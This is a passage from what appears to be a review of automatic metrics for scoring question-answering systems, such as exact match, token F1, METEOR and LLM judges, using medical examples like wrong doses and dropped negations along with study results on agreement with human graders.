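The wrong dose, the wrong drug and the missing "no" each change a single token, so the scores stay high.

When a system gets a negation wrong, its METEOR score also depends on whether it dropped or added the "no". If the reference is "no evidence of metastasis" and the system answers "evidence of metastasis", the METEOR score is 0.75. If the reference is "evidence of metastasis" and the system adds a "no", recall is perfect and the METEOR score is 0.95, so missing a metastasis scores higher than reporting one that isn't there. F1 is 0.86 in both cases.

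Chen and colleagues also tested whether metrics score the better of two answers to the same question higher. They wrote 200 pairs, including negations and swapped roles, and gave half a point for a tie. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy was 53.5% for BLEU-1, 54% for ROUGE-L, 58% for METEOR and 80% for LERC, where guessing would give 50%. Because they designed both answers in each pair to overlap with the reference about equally, ordinary test questions should be easier.

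*Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores fell after harmless and harmful edits to spine scan reports. Replacing words with synonyms lowered BLEU by 14.2% and BERTScore by 6.6%. Reversing a negation lowered the score by 6.6%, and naming the wrong vertebral level lowered it by 5.3%. The paper does not specify the metric for the last two figures, but its chart of the edits shows BERTScore. If they are BERTScore figures, that metric fell as much for harmless synonyms as for a reversed negation.

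However, at least one synonym edit changed the meaning of an answer by replacing "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion", which radiologists classify as a kind of herniation. Part of the drop in scores for paraphrases may therefore be justified.

#### Word order

"Warfarin before aspirin" reverses an instruction, while "June 2, 1943" only reformats "2 June 1943", yet every metric gives the two answers the same score. Exact match and BLEU-4 give both 0, and F1 and BLEU-1 give both 1. METEOR accounts for word order, but it gives both 0.5 because each has three matches in three chunks.

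When an answer paraphrases the reference, swapping its subject and object may not change METEOR's chunk penalty. One of the MOCHA pairs asks for a description of Taylor, who gave Kendall a raise. The reference is "As someone who appreciates what Kendall does". "Taylor appreciates Kendall" was rated 5 and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" 1. Both answers match the reference on "appreciates" and "Kendall", in two chunks, so both score 0.40 on F1, 0.18 on BLEU-1 and 0.15 on METEOR.

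In longer texts, metrics that count single words also fail to detect sentences in the wrong place. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) reports a test in which a sentence was moved from a clinical note's assessment and plan into the patient's history. The note's score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words as F1 does, did not change.

#### Very short answers

BLEU-4 scores every answer of three words or fewer 0, whether it is right or wrong. "Aspirin before warfarin" scores 0 even against itself, so the 0 for the reversed order does not reflect the error. BLEU-2 would give the correct order 1 and the reverse 0.

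Short answers remove most false credit. If the question asks only for the number of milligrams and the reference is "25", the answer "50" gets 0 on every metric. When both answers are a single token, F1 and BLEU-1 equal exact match. Simple metrics can be more accurate than a trained one on such answers. For a MOCHA question about a character's age, the trained metric LERC gave the answer "19" the top score of 5 although the reference was "18", while BLEU-1 gave it 0.

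### Why no cutoff separates the wrong dose from the rewording

An evaluator can turn a graded score into a right-or-wrong judgment by accepting every answer that reaches a chosen cutoff. The correct rewording of the metoprolol answer has an F1 of 0.50 and the answer with the wrong dose has 0.80, so any cutoff that accepts the rewording also accepts the wrong dose. The wrong answer also scores higher on BLEU-1 and METEOR, so the same is true of them. Both answers score 0 on exact match and BLEU-4, so any cutoff treats them alike.

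Combining the metrics does not help either. The answer with the wrong dose scores at least as high as the rewording on all of them, so any weighted average with positive weights ranks it higher. To rank the rewording higher, the evaluator would have to reward answers for overlapping less with the reference.

ROUGE-L has the same problem, and researchers often use it with a cutoff. Its balanced version gives the wrong dose 0.80 and the rewording 0.33. According to *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), studies of methods for detecting false statements by language models have counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is above 0.3 or above 0.5. A cutoff of 0.3 would accept both metoprolol answers, while 0.5 would accept only the wrong dose.

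Valjakka and colleagues tested how well the best possible cutoff works. One person labeled 900 answers as factually correct or not. Three small language models had given these answers to questions from three datasets. For each model, the researchers tried every cutoff from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that agreed best with the labels. This gives the metrics an unfair advantage, since an evaluator normally has to choose the cutoff before seeing the labels.

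| Metric | Best cutoffs for the three models | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 to 0.07 | 197 | 48 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| METEOR (NLTK) | 0.09 to 0.13 | 164 | 99 | 0.38 to 0.42 |

Two people who labelled the same 300 answers reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81. Even with the best cutoffs, ROUGE-L misjudged 27% of the answers and METEOR 29%. These cutoffs were far below 0.3, probably because the models wrote sentences and the references were short.

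Part of the shortfall comes from the task. The labels judged everything an answer said, so an answer with the right name and a false extra detail counted as wrong. A short reference is usually not enough to catch such a detail. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that ROUGE, at the usual cutoff of 0.3, missed many wrong answers when checked against three human annotators, though the 200 answers in this test over-represented cases where ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed.

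Adding references can make the correct rewording score above the wrong dose. If "25 mg of metoprolol two times a day" is a second reference, the rewording scores 1 on exact match and F1, while the wrong dose stays at 0 and 0.80. But a correct answer whose wording isn't listed can still score below the wrong dose. "Metoprolol 25 mg bid", which uses the doctors' abbreviation for twice a day, gets an F1 of 0.67.

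DROP's number check also works for this pair. It would give the wrong dose an F1 of 0 and leave the rewording at 0.50. But it would not change the scores of "metformin 25 mg twice daily" (0.80) or the answer with the missing "no" (0.86).

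## How well each metric agrees with human judges

Hand-picked answers show which errors a metric can make, but not how often it makes them on real test sets. To measure that, researchers ask people to rate a sample of real answers, then check how closely each metric's scores follow the ratings.

### How the studies work

Raters see the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and often the source text. They mark the candidate as correct or incorrect, or rate it on a scale such as 1 to 5. The researchers then score the same answers with each metric and compute the correlation between scores and ratings, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r is highest when scores and ratings lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order of the answers matters. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that the metric and the raters put in the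 same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the same data τ is usually lower than ρ, so a τ from one paper is not comparable with a ρ from another.

Answer-level correlation compares scores and ratings for single answers. System-level correlation compares the average score of each system with its average rating.

Some researchers remove answers that match a reference exactly before they collect ratings, because those answers need no judging. This can greatly change the correlation (r) between a metric and the ratings. Suppose a system answers ten questions, and six answers match the reference exactly, each with an F1 of 1 and a rating of 5. Of the other four, two have an F1 of 0.67 and two have an F1 of 0, and in each pair raters give one answer a 5 and the other a 1. F1 doesn't predict the ratings of these four difficult answers, so r is 0 for them, but r is 0.51 over the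 whole test set.

Exact match drops out of such a study altogether. It gives 0 to every remaining answer, and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

### METEOR's lead in 2019

In 2019, Chen and colleagues rated 500 answers from NarrativeQA, 500 from ROPES and 300 from SemEval-2018 Task 11, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. They made the SemEval questions free-text by using the correct option as the reference. A model that is small by today's standards answered the NarrativeQA and SemEval questions, and a BERT model answered the ROPES questions. The researchers removed exact matches, and two of them rated each remaining answer from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the information in the reference. Their ratings agreed closely, with a ρ of at least 0.94 on each dataset. The table gives the ρ between each metric and the ratings.

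| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.617 | 0.443 | – |
| BLEU-4 | 0.563 | 0.437 | – |
| METEOR | 0.752 | 0.642 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.707 | 0.570 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.733 | 0.406 | 0.448 |
| Token F1 | – | – | 0.591 |

METEOR agreed best with human judges on both free-text datasets. Its lead over ROUGE-L was larger on SemEval, whose answers share fewer words with the source text. Chen and colleagues concluded that METEOR deserved the most consideration for generated answers.

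That advice is based on one model per dataset, and it doesn't show how METEOR compares with token F1, because the study never scored the same answers with both. The F1 figure comes only from ROPES, where wrong answers often share a word with the right one.

### METEOR's lower rank in 2021

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, got a different ranking. They used 942 answer pairs from SQuAD, 3,658 from NQ-open, a set of Google search questions, and a smaller German set. Human judges had labelled each pair as different, similar or equivalent in meaning. The researchers computed correlations with these labels separately for pairs that share no words (an F1 of 0) and pairs that share some. They also tested their own metric, SAS, which feeds both answers together into a language model trained to rate sentence similarity. The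 table gives Pearson's r.

| Metric | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Token F1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.37 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

When two answers share some words, METEOR agrees with human judges less than F1 and ROUGE-L do. F1 and BLEU are 0 for every pair with no shared words, so they cannot distinguish between these pairs, which make up 85% of NQ-open. METEOR does better on such pairs because it can match stems and synonyms, but its correlation with human judgments is still weak.

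Disagreement between human judges limits how high any of these figures could go. On SQuAD, two annotators' labels correlated at 0.61 for answer pairs with no shared words and 0.68 for the others, so SAS came close to human agreement.

### Why the two studies disagree about METEOR

Both studies include ROUGE-L, so it is the best point of comparison. METEOR correlated with human judgments more strongly than ROUGE-L in the 2019 study, but less strongly in the 2021 study on pairs with shared words. The choice of correlation coefficient does not explain the difference, because both papers also report Kendall's τ, which shows the same reversal. On NarrativeQA, τ is 0.614 for METEOR and 0.577 for ROUGE-L, while on SQuAD it is 0.37 for METEOR and 0.46 for ROUGE-L.

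METEOR's advantage is less visible in the 2021 study by Risch and colleagues than in the one by Chen and colleagues, partly because the 2021 study separates answer pairs that share words from those that don't. METEOR does better on pairs such as "thankful" and "grateful", which share no word. Chen and colleagues pooled these with the other pairs, so the advantage counted toward METEOR's overall correlation. In the 2021 study, the advantage appears only in the columns for pairs without shared words.

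The answers also differ, since each SQuAD pair consists of two spans that people marked for the same question, usually in the same paragraph. Such spans tend to differ in length rather than wording, as with "Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley", so synonym matching rarely applies. METEOR's formula also adds noise because the score depends on which answer is the reference, and that choice is arbitrary when both come from annotators. Under the 2005 version, "Priestley" scores 0.26 against "Joseph Priestley" and the reverse scores 0.45, while F1 is 0.67 either way.

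METEOR also trailed on NQ-open, where one answer in each pair came from a model, so the human spans do not fully explain its weaker agreement with human judges. Many NQ-open answers are short names, and METEOR's word-order penalty lowers scores most on short answers. Neither paper names the METEOR program it used, and different programs score short answers differently.

The evidence therefore favours METEOR for answers that a system writes in its own words, and F1 or ROUGE-L for short spans. A later test on recipes partly supports this. In *Decoding the Metrics Maze*, Frummet and Elsweiler (2024) used 298 cooking questions with correct answers in several styles, and had GPT-3 write wrong versions. For example, the correct answer to how much fat to reserve was 1 cup, and the wrong version was "You should reserve 2 cups of fat". The table gives average scores out of 100.

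| Answers | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Token F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 21.9 | 38.7 | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| Short, wrong | 1.8 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 26.3 |
| Full sentence, correct | 34.6 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| Full sentence, wrong | 38.9 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 56.5 |

BLEU, ROUGE-L, F1 and METEOR all separate correct short answers from wrong ones. With full sentences, BLEU and ROUGE-L score the wrong answers higher, F1 barely distinguishes them, and only METEOR clearly favors the correct ones. Its 5.5-point lead is enough to show up in an average but too small to sort single answers. The 32 people who rated the correct answers preferred full sentences to short ones, even though the metrics did worst on full sentences.

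For long texts, the choice among overlap metrics may hardly matter. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared them with human grades for 45 solutions to legal problems and found correlations of 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR. The correlations fell when the study controlled for solution length, so some of the agreement comes from longer solutions getting better grades.

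### Exact match and F1 on language models' answers

The answers in the 2019 and 2021 studies came from annotators or from older, smaller models. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared metrics with human judgments of answers from eight language models. They drew 50 questions from each of four datasets with extractive answers: Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Discarding questions with a faulty reference answer left 161 questions and 1,288 model answers, which people marked as correct or incorrect. The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation (r) with the human verdicts, averaged over the eight models.

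| Scoring method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, cutoff 0.5 | 0.40 |
| LLM judge, Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |

Exact match can correlate poorly with human judgments even when every answer it accepts is correct. Suppose people accept 80 out of 100 answers, and exact match accepts 15 of those 80 and none of the others. Its correlation with the human judgments is only 0.21 because it rejects 65 correct answers.

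The 0.22 correlation for exact match may also be too low for typical test sets. Over roughly 1,000 questions from each dataset, Llama 3.1 70B had an exact match score of 61% on Quoref and 34% on DROP. Yet none of its 161 rated answers matched the reference exactly, which would almost never happen with random sampling. Perhaps the rated sample contained unusually few exact matches, or perhaps the comparison was stricter than SQuAD's. Either would weaken the correlation. The paper's example of a miss is "93.5%" against "93.5", which SQuAD's clean-up would count as a match.

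The result for token F1 depends on the cutoff. Ho and colleagues tried six:

| F1 cutoff | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.404 | 0.379 | 0.242 | 0.237 |

Lower cutoffs work better because these models often answer in full sentences. But even the best cutoff agrees with human judges much less than the weakest LLM judge does.

### Single answers and whole systems

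Overlap metrics look much better when the aim is to rank systems. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) measured both levels of agreement on questions about facts well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not elsewhere. Most reference answers are short noun phrases, many of them names. The table covers the text questions and uses human verdicts on whether each answer is correct. chrF is an overlap metric that counts runs of characters instead of words.

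| Metric | Whole systems | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.733 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.833 | 0.477 |
| chrF | 0.867 | 0.594 |
| LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.950 | 0.790 |

Libovický and colleagues write that BLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF all score above 0.85 for agreement with human judges on whole systems, but their table supports this only for chrF. ROUGE-L also exceeds 0.85, at 0.883, if an answer has to be true, relevant and well formed as well as correct. They attribute the strong results to the many names, which leave little room for rewording.

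The two columns are not strictly comparable, since the first uses Spearman's ρ and the second a form of Pearson's r. Each system-level figure is also an average of correlations, each computed over only a few systems. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9.

System-level agreement is higher because errors on single answers can cancel out. Suppose exact match rejects 40% of every system's correct answers. A system with 60 correct answers out of 100 then scores 36, and one with 50 scores 30. The ranking is right, although exact match has wrongly rejected 24 of the first system's answers and 20 of the second's. If the better system writes in full sentences and exact match rejects 60% of its correct answers, it scores 24 and drops to second place. A high system-level correlation therefore applies to a new comparison only if the new systems answer in a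 similar style.

When the task is hard, LLM judges also agree with humans less on single answers than on model averages. *LegalScope* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, compared a judge with two lawyers on 280 answers about real cases. The correlation was 0.312 for single answers and 0.703 after averaging by model. On exam questions with reference answers, the correlation for single answers was 0.910.

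### LLM judges and their errors

An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, which accounts for most of its lead over exact match and F1. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, found that scores from Google's Gemini correlated with human ratings at ρ = 0.86, compared with less than 0.5 for exact match and F1. In one example, the reference named the broad region that cyclones affect, and the candidate answer listed the states in that region. The candidate scored 0 on both exact match and F1.

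LLM judges are much less reliable on some kinds of answers than on others. In the study by Ho and colleagues, the best judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names, but only 0.35 for job titles. When the reference was "actor", the judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", but the human annotator did not. The judge also accepted "hip hop artist" for someone whom the reference described as a professional wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. The job title figure is uncertain because it is based on only nine questions, each answered by eight models. The correlation for dates was perfect, but it is based on only two questions.

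Ho and colleagues also checked whether model judges favour their own answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 5.8% of its own non-matching answers when six other judges all rejected them, compared with less than 1% for the three other models tested. A clear reference answer probably limits this bias. Leaving the source passage out of the prompt raised the best judge's correlation from 0.85 to 0.91.

Other automatic judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, compared an automatic judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with people's verdicts. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, including some that were correct but not very specific, and wrongly accepted 0.9%.

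Averaging does not always remove these errors. In CUS-QA, the judge's verdicts differed from people's on about 9% of answers to text questions, and it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. But it misjudged answers to the same questions from one model after another, including some about the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava. Such errors shift every system's score in much the same way, so they distort rankings less than accuracy figures.

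A judge that sees only the reference is also misled by errors in the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 answers that were factually correct but did not agree with the dataset's references. Judges with only the references gave these answers an average of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

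For these reasons, a judge should be checked against human verdicts on the kind of answers it will score, but few researchers do this. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on measuring how confident language models are in their answers. Of these, 61 used an automatic method to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of the 61 checked that method against human verdicts. The choice of method can affect a paper's main result. When Ilia and Aziz scored answers with poor methods, the best measure of confidence often fell from first place to between fourth and sixth of seven.

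*ListQA* reports one such check, in which people graded 3,313 list items from about 200 questions and three models. The judge's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the human ones. When smaller judges rescored one model's answers, even the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, ranked them almost exactly as the 120-billion-parameter judge did (ρ = 0.972), so a small judge may be enough for short factual items.

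### Exact match first, then a judge

Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, and LLM judges accept many of the correct answers it rejects. Two-stage scoring combines the two methods. An answer that matches a reference gets a score of 1, and an LLM judge scores the rest.

Feng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this order. They collected five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and had annotators look up the facts without seeing the reference answers. Of the 384 answers with a clear verdict, 272 were correct. The table shows each method's average score for wrong answers, and how far its average for correct answers fell below 1. Both should be close to 0. BEM and PEDANTS are small trained models that judge whether two answers are equivalent. FactForm is the researchers' own method, in which an LLM accepts answers that match the references and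 checks the others against facts retrieved from Wikipedia.

| Method | Average score of wrong answers | Shortfall on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| LLM judge, references only | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Exact match gave almost no credit to wrong answers but rejected about four in five correct ones. A match is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a miss is very weak evidence that it is wrong. Checking whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer is an easy improvement for wordy models, though it credits somewhat more wrong answers.

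Several projects now score answers with rules first and use a judge only for the rest. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses exact match for search questions and calls OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna only after a miss. *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark on scientific diagrams, uses its matching rules when their confidence is at least 0.85 and a judge otherwise. In a check of Diagram-MMU's scoring, the rules agreed with human votes on 129 of 130 answers, and the judge agreed on 66 of 70.

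A model judge adds little when simple rules can extract a short numerical answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built on a national exam, compared GPT-5 as a judge with rule-based grading on questions whose answers are whole numbers. The two agreed on 99.31% of the 70,431 outputs where the rules could extract a final answer. The rules found no answer in about a quarter of all outputs, and those still need a judge.

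Two-stage scoring also saves money, since the judge sees only the answers that the first stage marks wrong. Ho and colleagues compared this method with judging every answer, and for seven of the eight models the scores differed by less than one point out of 100.

The drawback is that the judge can't correct a wrong answer accepted in the first stage. Such errors are rare with exact match but become common if the first stage is looser. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), on questions about Indian financial regulation, follows exact match with a fuzzy string comparison and accepts a similarity of 0.72 or more. "June 16, 1911" and "June 16, 1909" have a similarity of about 0.83, so the wrong year passes. The paper reports a score in which the judge can only overturn rejections, but only as a sensitivity check. Its main results use the rules alone and the judge alone.

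### Token F1 with a cutoff as a cheap substitute

Evaluators who can't afford a judge might use token F1 with a cutoff instead, but the best cutoff varies from study to study. Ho and colleagues got their best result at 0.3, the lowest value they tried. Ilia and Aziz tested several metrics on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. F1 with a cutoff of 0.2 did moderately well, as did ROUGE-L at 0.3. ROUGE-L at 0.1 and two LLM judges did well, while exact match and BLEU with a cutoff of 0.6 were among the worst.

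In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested F1 on a narrower task. Their method trains a model so that its answers to the same question agree when they are correct and differ when they are wrong. Agreement among the answers serves as a measure of confidence. With 16 answers per question, this takes 136 judge calls, of which 120 compare pairs of answers and 16 check each answer against the reference.

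Yu and colleagues replaced the 120 calls with token F1 in both training and testing, and counted two answers as equivalent if their F1 reached a cutoff. They chose the cutoff for each model family by comparing F1 with the judge on training data, which gave 0.50 for Llama and Mistral and 0.80 for Qwen.

Replacing the judge with F1 changed the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy by at most 0.01 for all three model families. But confidence became worse at separating correct from incorrect answers. The average loss in AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.023 for Llama to 0.062 for Mistral. The loss was at most 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose answers are short names. On MS MARCO, whose answers are free-form sentences, it reached 0.149 for Qwen and 0.131 for Mistral, probably because F1 treated paraphrases as different answers.

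Yu and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide which answers were correct when they measured these results. Their test therefore supports using F1 to group similar short answers with little compute, but not to replace a judge in grading them. A cutoff must also be fitted to each model, which requires a sample of verdicts from a judge or people.

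## Short medical answers: when exactness counts more than overlap

Many medical questions have answers of a few words, such as a dose, a side of the body or a test result. Changing a single token often makes such an answer wrong, and someone may act on the answer.

### The argument for exactness

Each wrong answer in this table differs from its reference in one token.

| Error | Reference | Candidate | Token F1 |
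|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | methotrexate 10 mg weekly | methotrexate 10 mg daily | 0.75 |
| Unit | levothyroxine 50 mcg | levothyroxine 50 mg | 0.67 |
| Side | right upper lobe | left upper lobe | 0.67 |
| Test value | potassium 2.9 | potassium 3.9 | 0.50 |
| Test result | HIV positive | HIV negative | 0.50 |

People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake has killed patients. Doctors prescribe levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in micrograms (mcg), so 50 mg instead of 50 mcg is a thousandfold overdose. A potassium level of 2.9 is too low, while 3.9 is normal. Token F1 gives all five wrong answers at least 0.5, including 0.80 for the doubled metoprolol dose and 0.86 for the missing "no", while exact match gives each of them 0.

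Partial credit makes sense when a partly matching answer is partly useful. Someone who reads "monsoon trough" instead of "movement of the monsoon trough" has most of what they asked for. A patient who reads the wrong methotrexate schedule is worse off than one who gets no answer, because a plausible schedule gives them no reason to check. An absurd answer, such as the name of a city, would probably do less harm, but token F1 scores it 0. Among wrong answers, token F1 therefore gives the most credit to those people are most likely to act on.

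Exact match errs almost entirely by rejecting correct answers, though in rare cases it accepts a wrong one, such as when it treats "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" as the same. Token F1 can both underrate correct answers and overrate wrong ones. When judging whether a system is safe to use, overrating a bad system is the worse mistake because it can hurt patients, while underrating a good one wastes an opportunity.

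### Three systems and 100 questions

Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions. System A gets 80 answers right word for word and has one wrong token in each of the other 20 (F1 0.8 each). System B gets 85 right word for word, and its other 15 answers share no token with the reference. System C gets 70 right word for word, gives another 20 correct answers in different words (F1 0.5 each), and gives 10 unrelated answers.

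| System | Correct answers | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 80 |

A scores 11 points higher than B on F1, although A makes more errors and all of them look plausible. A would still score higher if its wrong answers averaged anything above 0.25 instead of 0.8. Replacing one token in an answer of two or more tokens leaves an F1 of at least 0.5, well above that threshold.

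Exact match puts A and B in the right order but ranks C last, 15 points behind B, even though C is the best of the three. F1 ranks the three systems in the reverse of the correct order.

Exact match and F1 differ most in how well adding accepted answers corrects their scores. If the evaluator adds C's 20 rewordings to the lists of accepted answers, C scores 90 on both metrics. The exact-match scores for A, B and C are then 80, 85 and 90, which are the true figures. The F1 scores are 96, 85 and 90, so A still leads, because adding references doesn't remove the partial credit F1 gives to answers with a wrong token. Even if the evaluator adds only 16 of the 20 rewordings, C's exact match is 86, enough to pass B.

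The case for exact match in medicine therefore depends on good lists of accepted answers. Without them, a correct answer can score as low as a wrong one because of its wording.

Medical researchers have used F1 more often than exact match. *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 studies, of which 32 reported F1, 29 accuracy, 10 exact match and 10 ROUGE. Its table has no row for BLEU or METEOR. The F1 count includes scores over words and scores over whole answers, so fewer than 32 studies may have used token F1.

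Studies of question answering on patients' notes usually report exact match and F1 together. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2024) found in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, a review of 47 papers, that these were the most popular metrics. In the paper that introduced emrQA, the most widely used dataset in the review, text within a few characters of the reference evidence also counted as an exact match.

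### How often correct medical answers fail to match

In *CliCR*, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) argued that exact match and F1 were not enough for medical terms. They reasoned that both metrics may be adequate for news because most answers there are proper names, which vary little. Medical answers are mostly common nouns with qualifiers, so their wording and word order vary more. Two terms with much the same meaning may share no words, as with "renal failure" and "kidney breakdown".

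The CliCR dataset has about 100,000 fill-in-the-blank questions. Each comes from the "learning points" at the end of a published case report, with a medical term removed. Accepted answers also include synonyms from UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System, which groups medical terms by concept. The synonyms add about four accepted answers per question on average.

Human scores were low even with the synonyms. On a sample of 100 questions, a reader with medical training scored 35% on exact match and 53.7% on F1, and a reader without medical training scored 31% and 45.1%. Differences in wording explain only part of the low scores, since about 16% of the sampled questions had no answer in the report.

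Šuster and Daelemans also tested several versions of one neural model. Two of them came out in a different order on different metrics:

| Version | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU-4 | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms marked and anonymised | 24.5 | 33.2 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Plain text | 14.9 | 33.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The plain-text version's answers averaged 3.7 tokens, compared with about 2.4 for the references. When the reference was "chest CT", it answered "interval CT scans of the chest", which exact match scores 0 even though it is the same kind of scan of the same body part. F1 gives that answer 0.57, only slightly more than the 0.50 it gives "abdominal CT", a scan of the wrong body part. Some of the 9.6-point gap on exact match therefore comes from correct answers being marked wrong, and the tie on F1 does not show how much.

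Embedding similarity, which compares the average meaning of the words in two answers, also gives credit to wrong answers. A baseline that did not use the case report got 2.1% of answers exactly right but had an embedding similarity of 0.30, because its wrong answers were on related medical subjects.

#### A cardiologist's review of 100 misses

Someone has to read the misses to find out how many are really errors. Wen, Elwazir and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adapting and evaluating a deep learning language model for clinical why-question answering*. Their BERT model copied text from clinical notes to answer questions such as why a patient's stress test was rescheduled. On 13,545 test questions, it scored 0.707 on exact match and 0.760 on F1. A cardiologist then reviewed 100 randomly chosen misses in which the model's output shared no token with the reference.

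| Cardiologist's finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Question too vague, or not answerable from the notes alone | 14 |
| System's answer as good as the reference | 6 |
| System's answer better than the reference | 12 |
| Both the answer and the reference wrong | 7 |
| System's answer wrong | 18 |
| System gave no answer | 43 |

After excluding bad questions and missing answers, 43 of the system's answers remained, and the cardiologist accepted 18. F1 would have recovered none of those 18. One accepted answer was "bacteremia" where the reference was "sepsis". Medical dictionaries treat these as different conditions, so a synonym list would probably have missed the match too.

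One doctor reviewed answers from one system, and the sample excluded answers that overlap with the reference. The review therefore measures false rejection but not how often F1 credits wrong answers.

Scores also depend heavily on the quality of the reference answers. In at least 19 of the 100 cases, the cardiologist thought the reference was wrong or inferior. For example, the reference gave "elevated white count" as the reason a doctor had prescribed the antibiotic Flagyl, but the cardiologist preferred the system's answer, "aspiration pneumonia".

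The problem persists in newer datasets. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, reports that reviewers found faults in 78 of 120 questions. In 16, the reference answer contradicted the patient's chart. One stated that the patient had no pitting edema (swelling that keeps a dent when pressed), although the examination had found it in both legs. Exact match then gives full marks to an answer that repeats the error and none to a correct one. Someone therefore needs to check the references before using strict scoring.

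#### Tumour names and half points

Exact match works better when answers come from a professional vocabulary. Mitchell, Szepietowski and colleagues (2022), in *A Question-and-Answer System to Extract Data From Free-Text Oncological Pathology Reports*, trained a BERT model to answer two questions about each report: which organ contains the tumour, and what kind of tumour it is. The reference answers came from certified tumour registrars, whose job is to extract such data.

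On the test reports, the new model scored 79.99% on exact match (3,254 of 4,068 answers) and 87.76% on F1. ClinicalBERT, an existing model trained the same way, scored 75.44% and 84.85%. Both metrics rank the new model higher, and the average F1 of the non-matching answers is almost identical for the two models, at 0.39 and 0.38, so F1 adds little to this comparison. Neither metric shows how many of the new model's 814 non-matching answers named the right tumour in different words.

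Some answers deserve partial credit, but word overlap is a poor way to assign it. In *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018), people scored models' answers by hand. For the question "which lobe is the lesion in?", with the reference "right upper lobe", the answer "right lung" earned half a point. For the question "where is the lesion?", "right upper lobe" and "right lung" both earned a full point.

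If the reference answer is "right upper lobe", token F1 gives "right lung" 0.40 and "left upper lobe" 0.67, regardless of the question. The answer that names the wrong lung therefore scores higher than the one that names the correct lung but omits the lobe.

Lau and colleagues also found that BLEU favoured a baseline that always answered "no". On questions with a limited choice of answers, this baseline was right 48.9% of the time and scored 0.832 on BLEU, while the most accurate model was right 60.6% of the time and scored 0.168. A baseline that gives the right word about half the time should score about 0.5 on such short answers, so the scoring script probably added to the distortion. It deleted 172 very common words before scoring, and many standard lists of such words include "no" and "not". Scripts that score medical answers should keep both words.

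#### Results from 2026

The models in these four studies date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly chose their answers from a text or a fixed set, unlike current language models.

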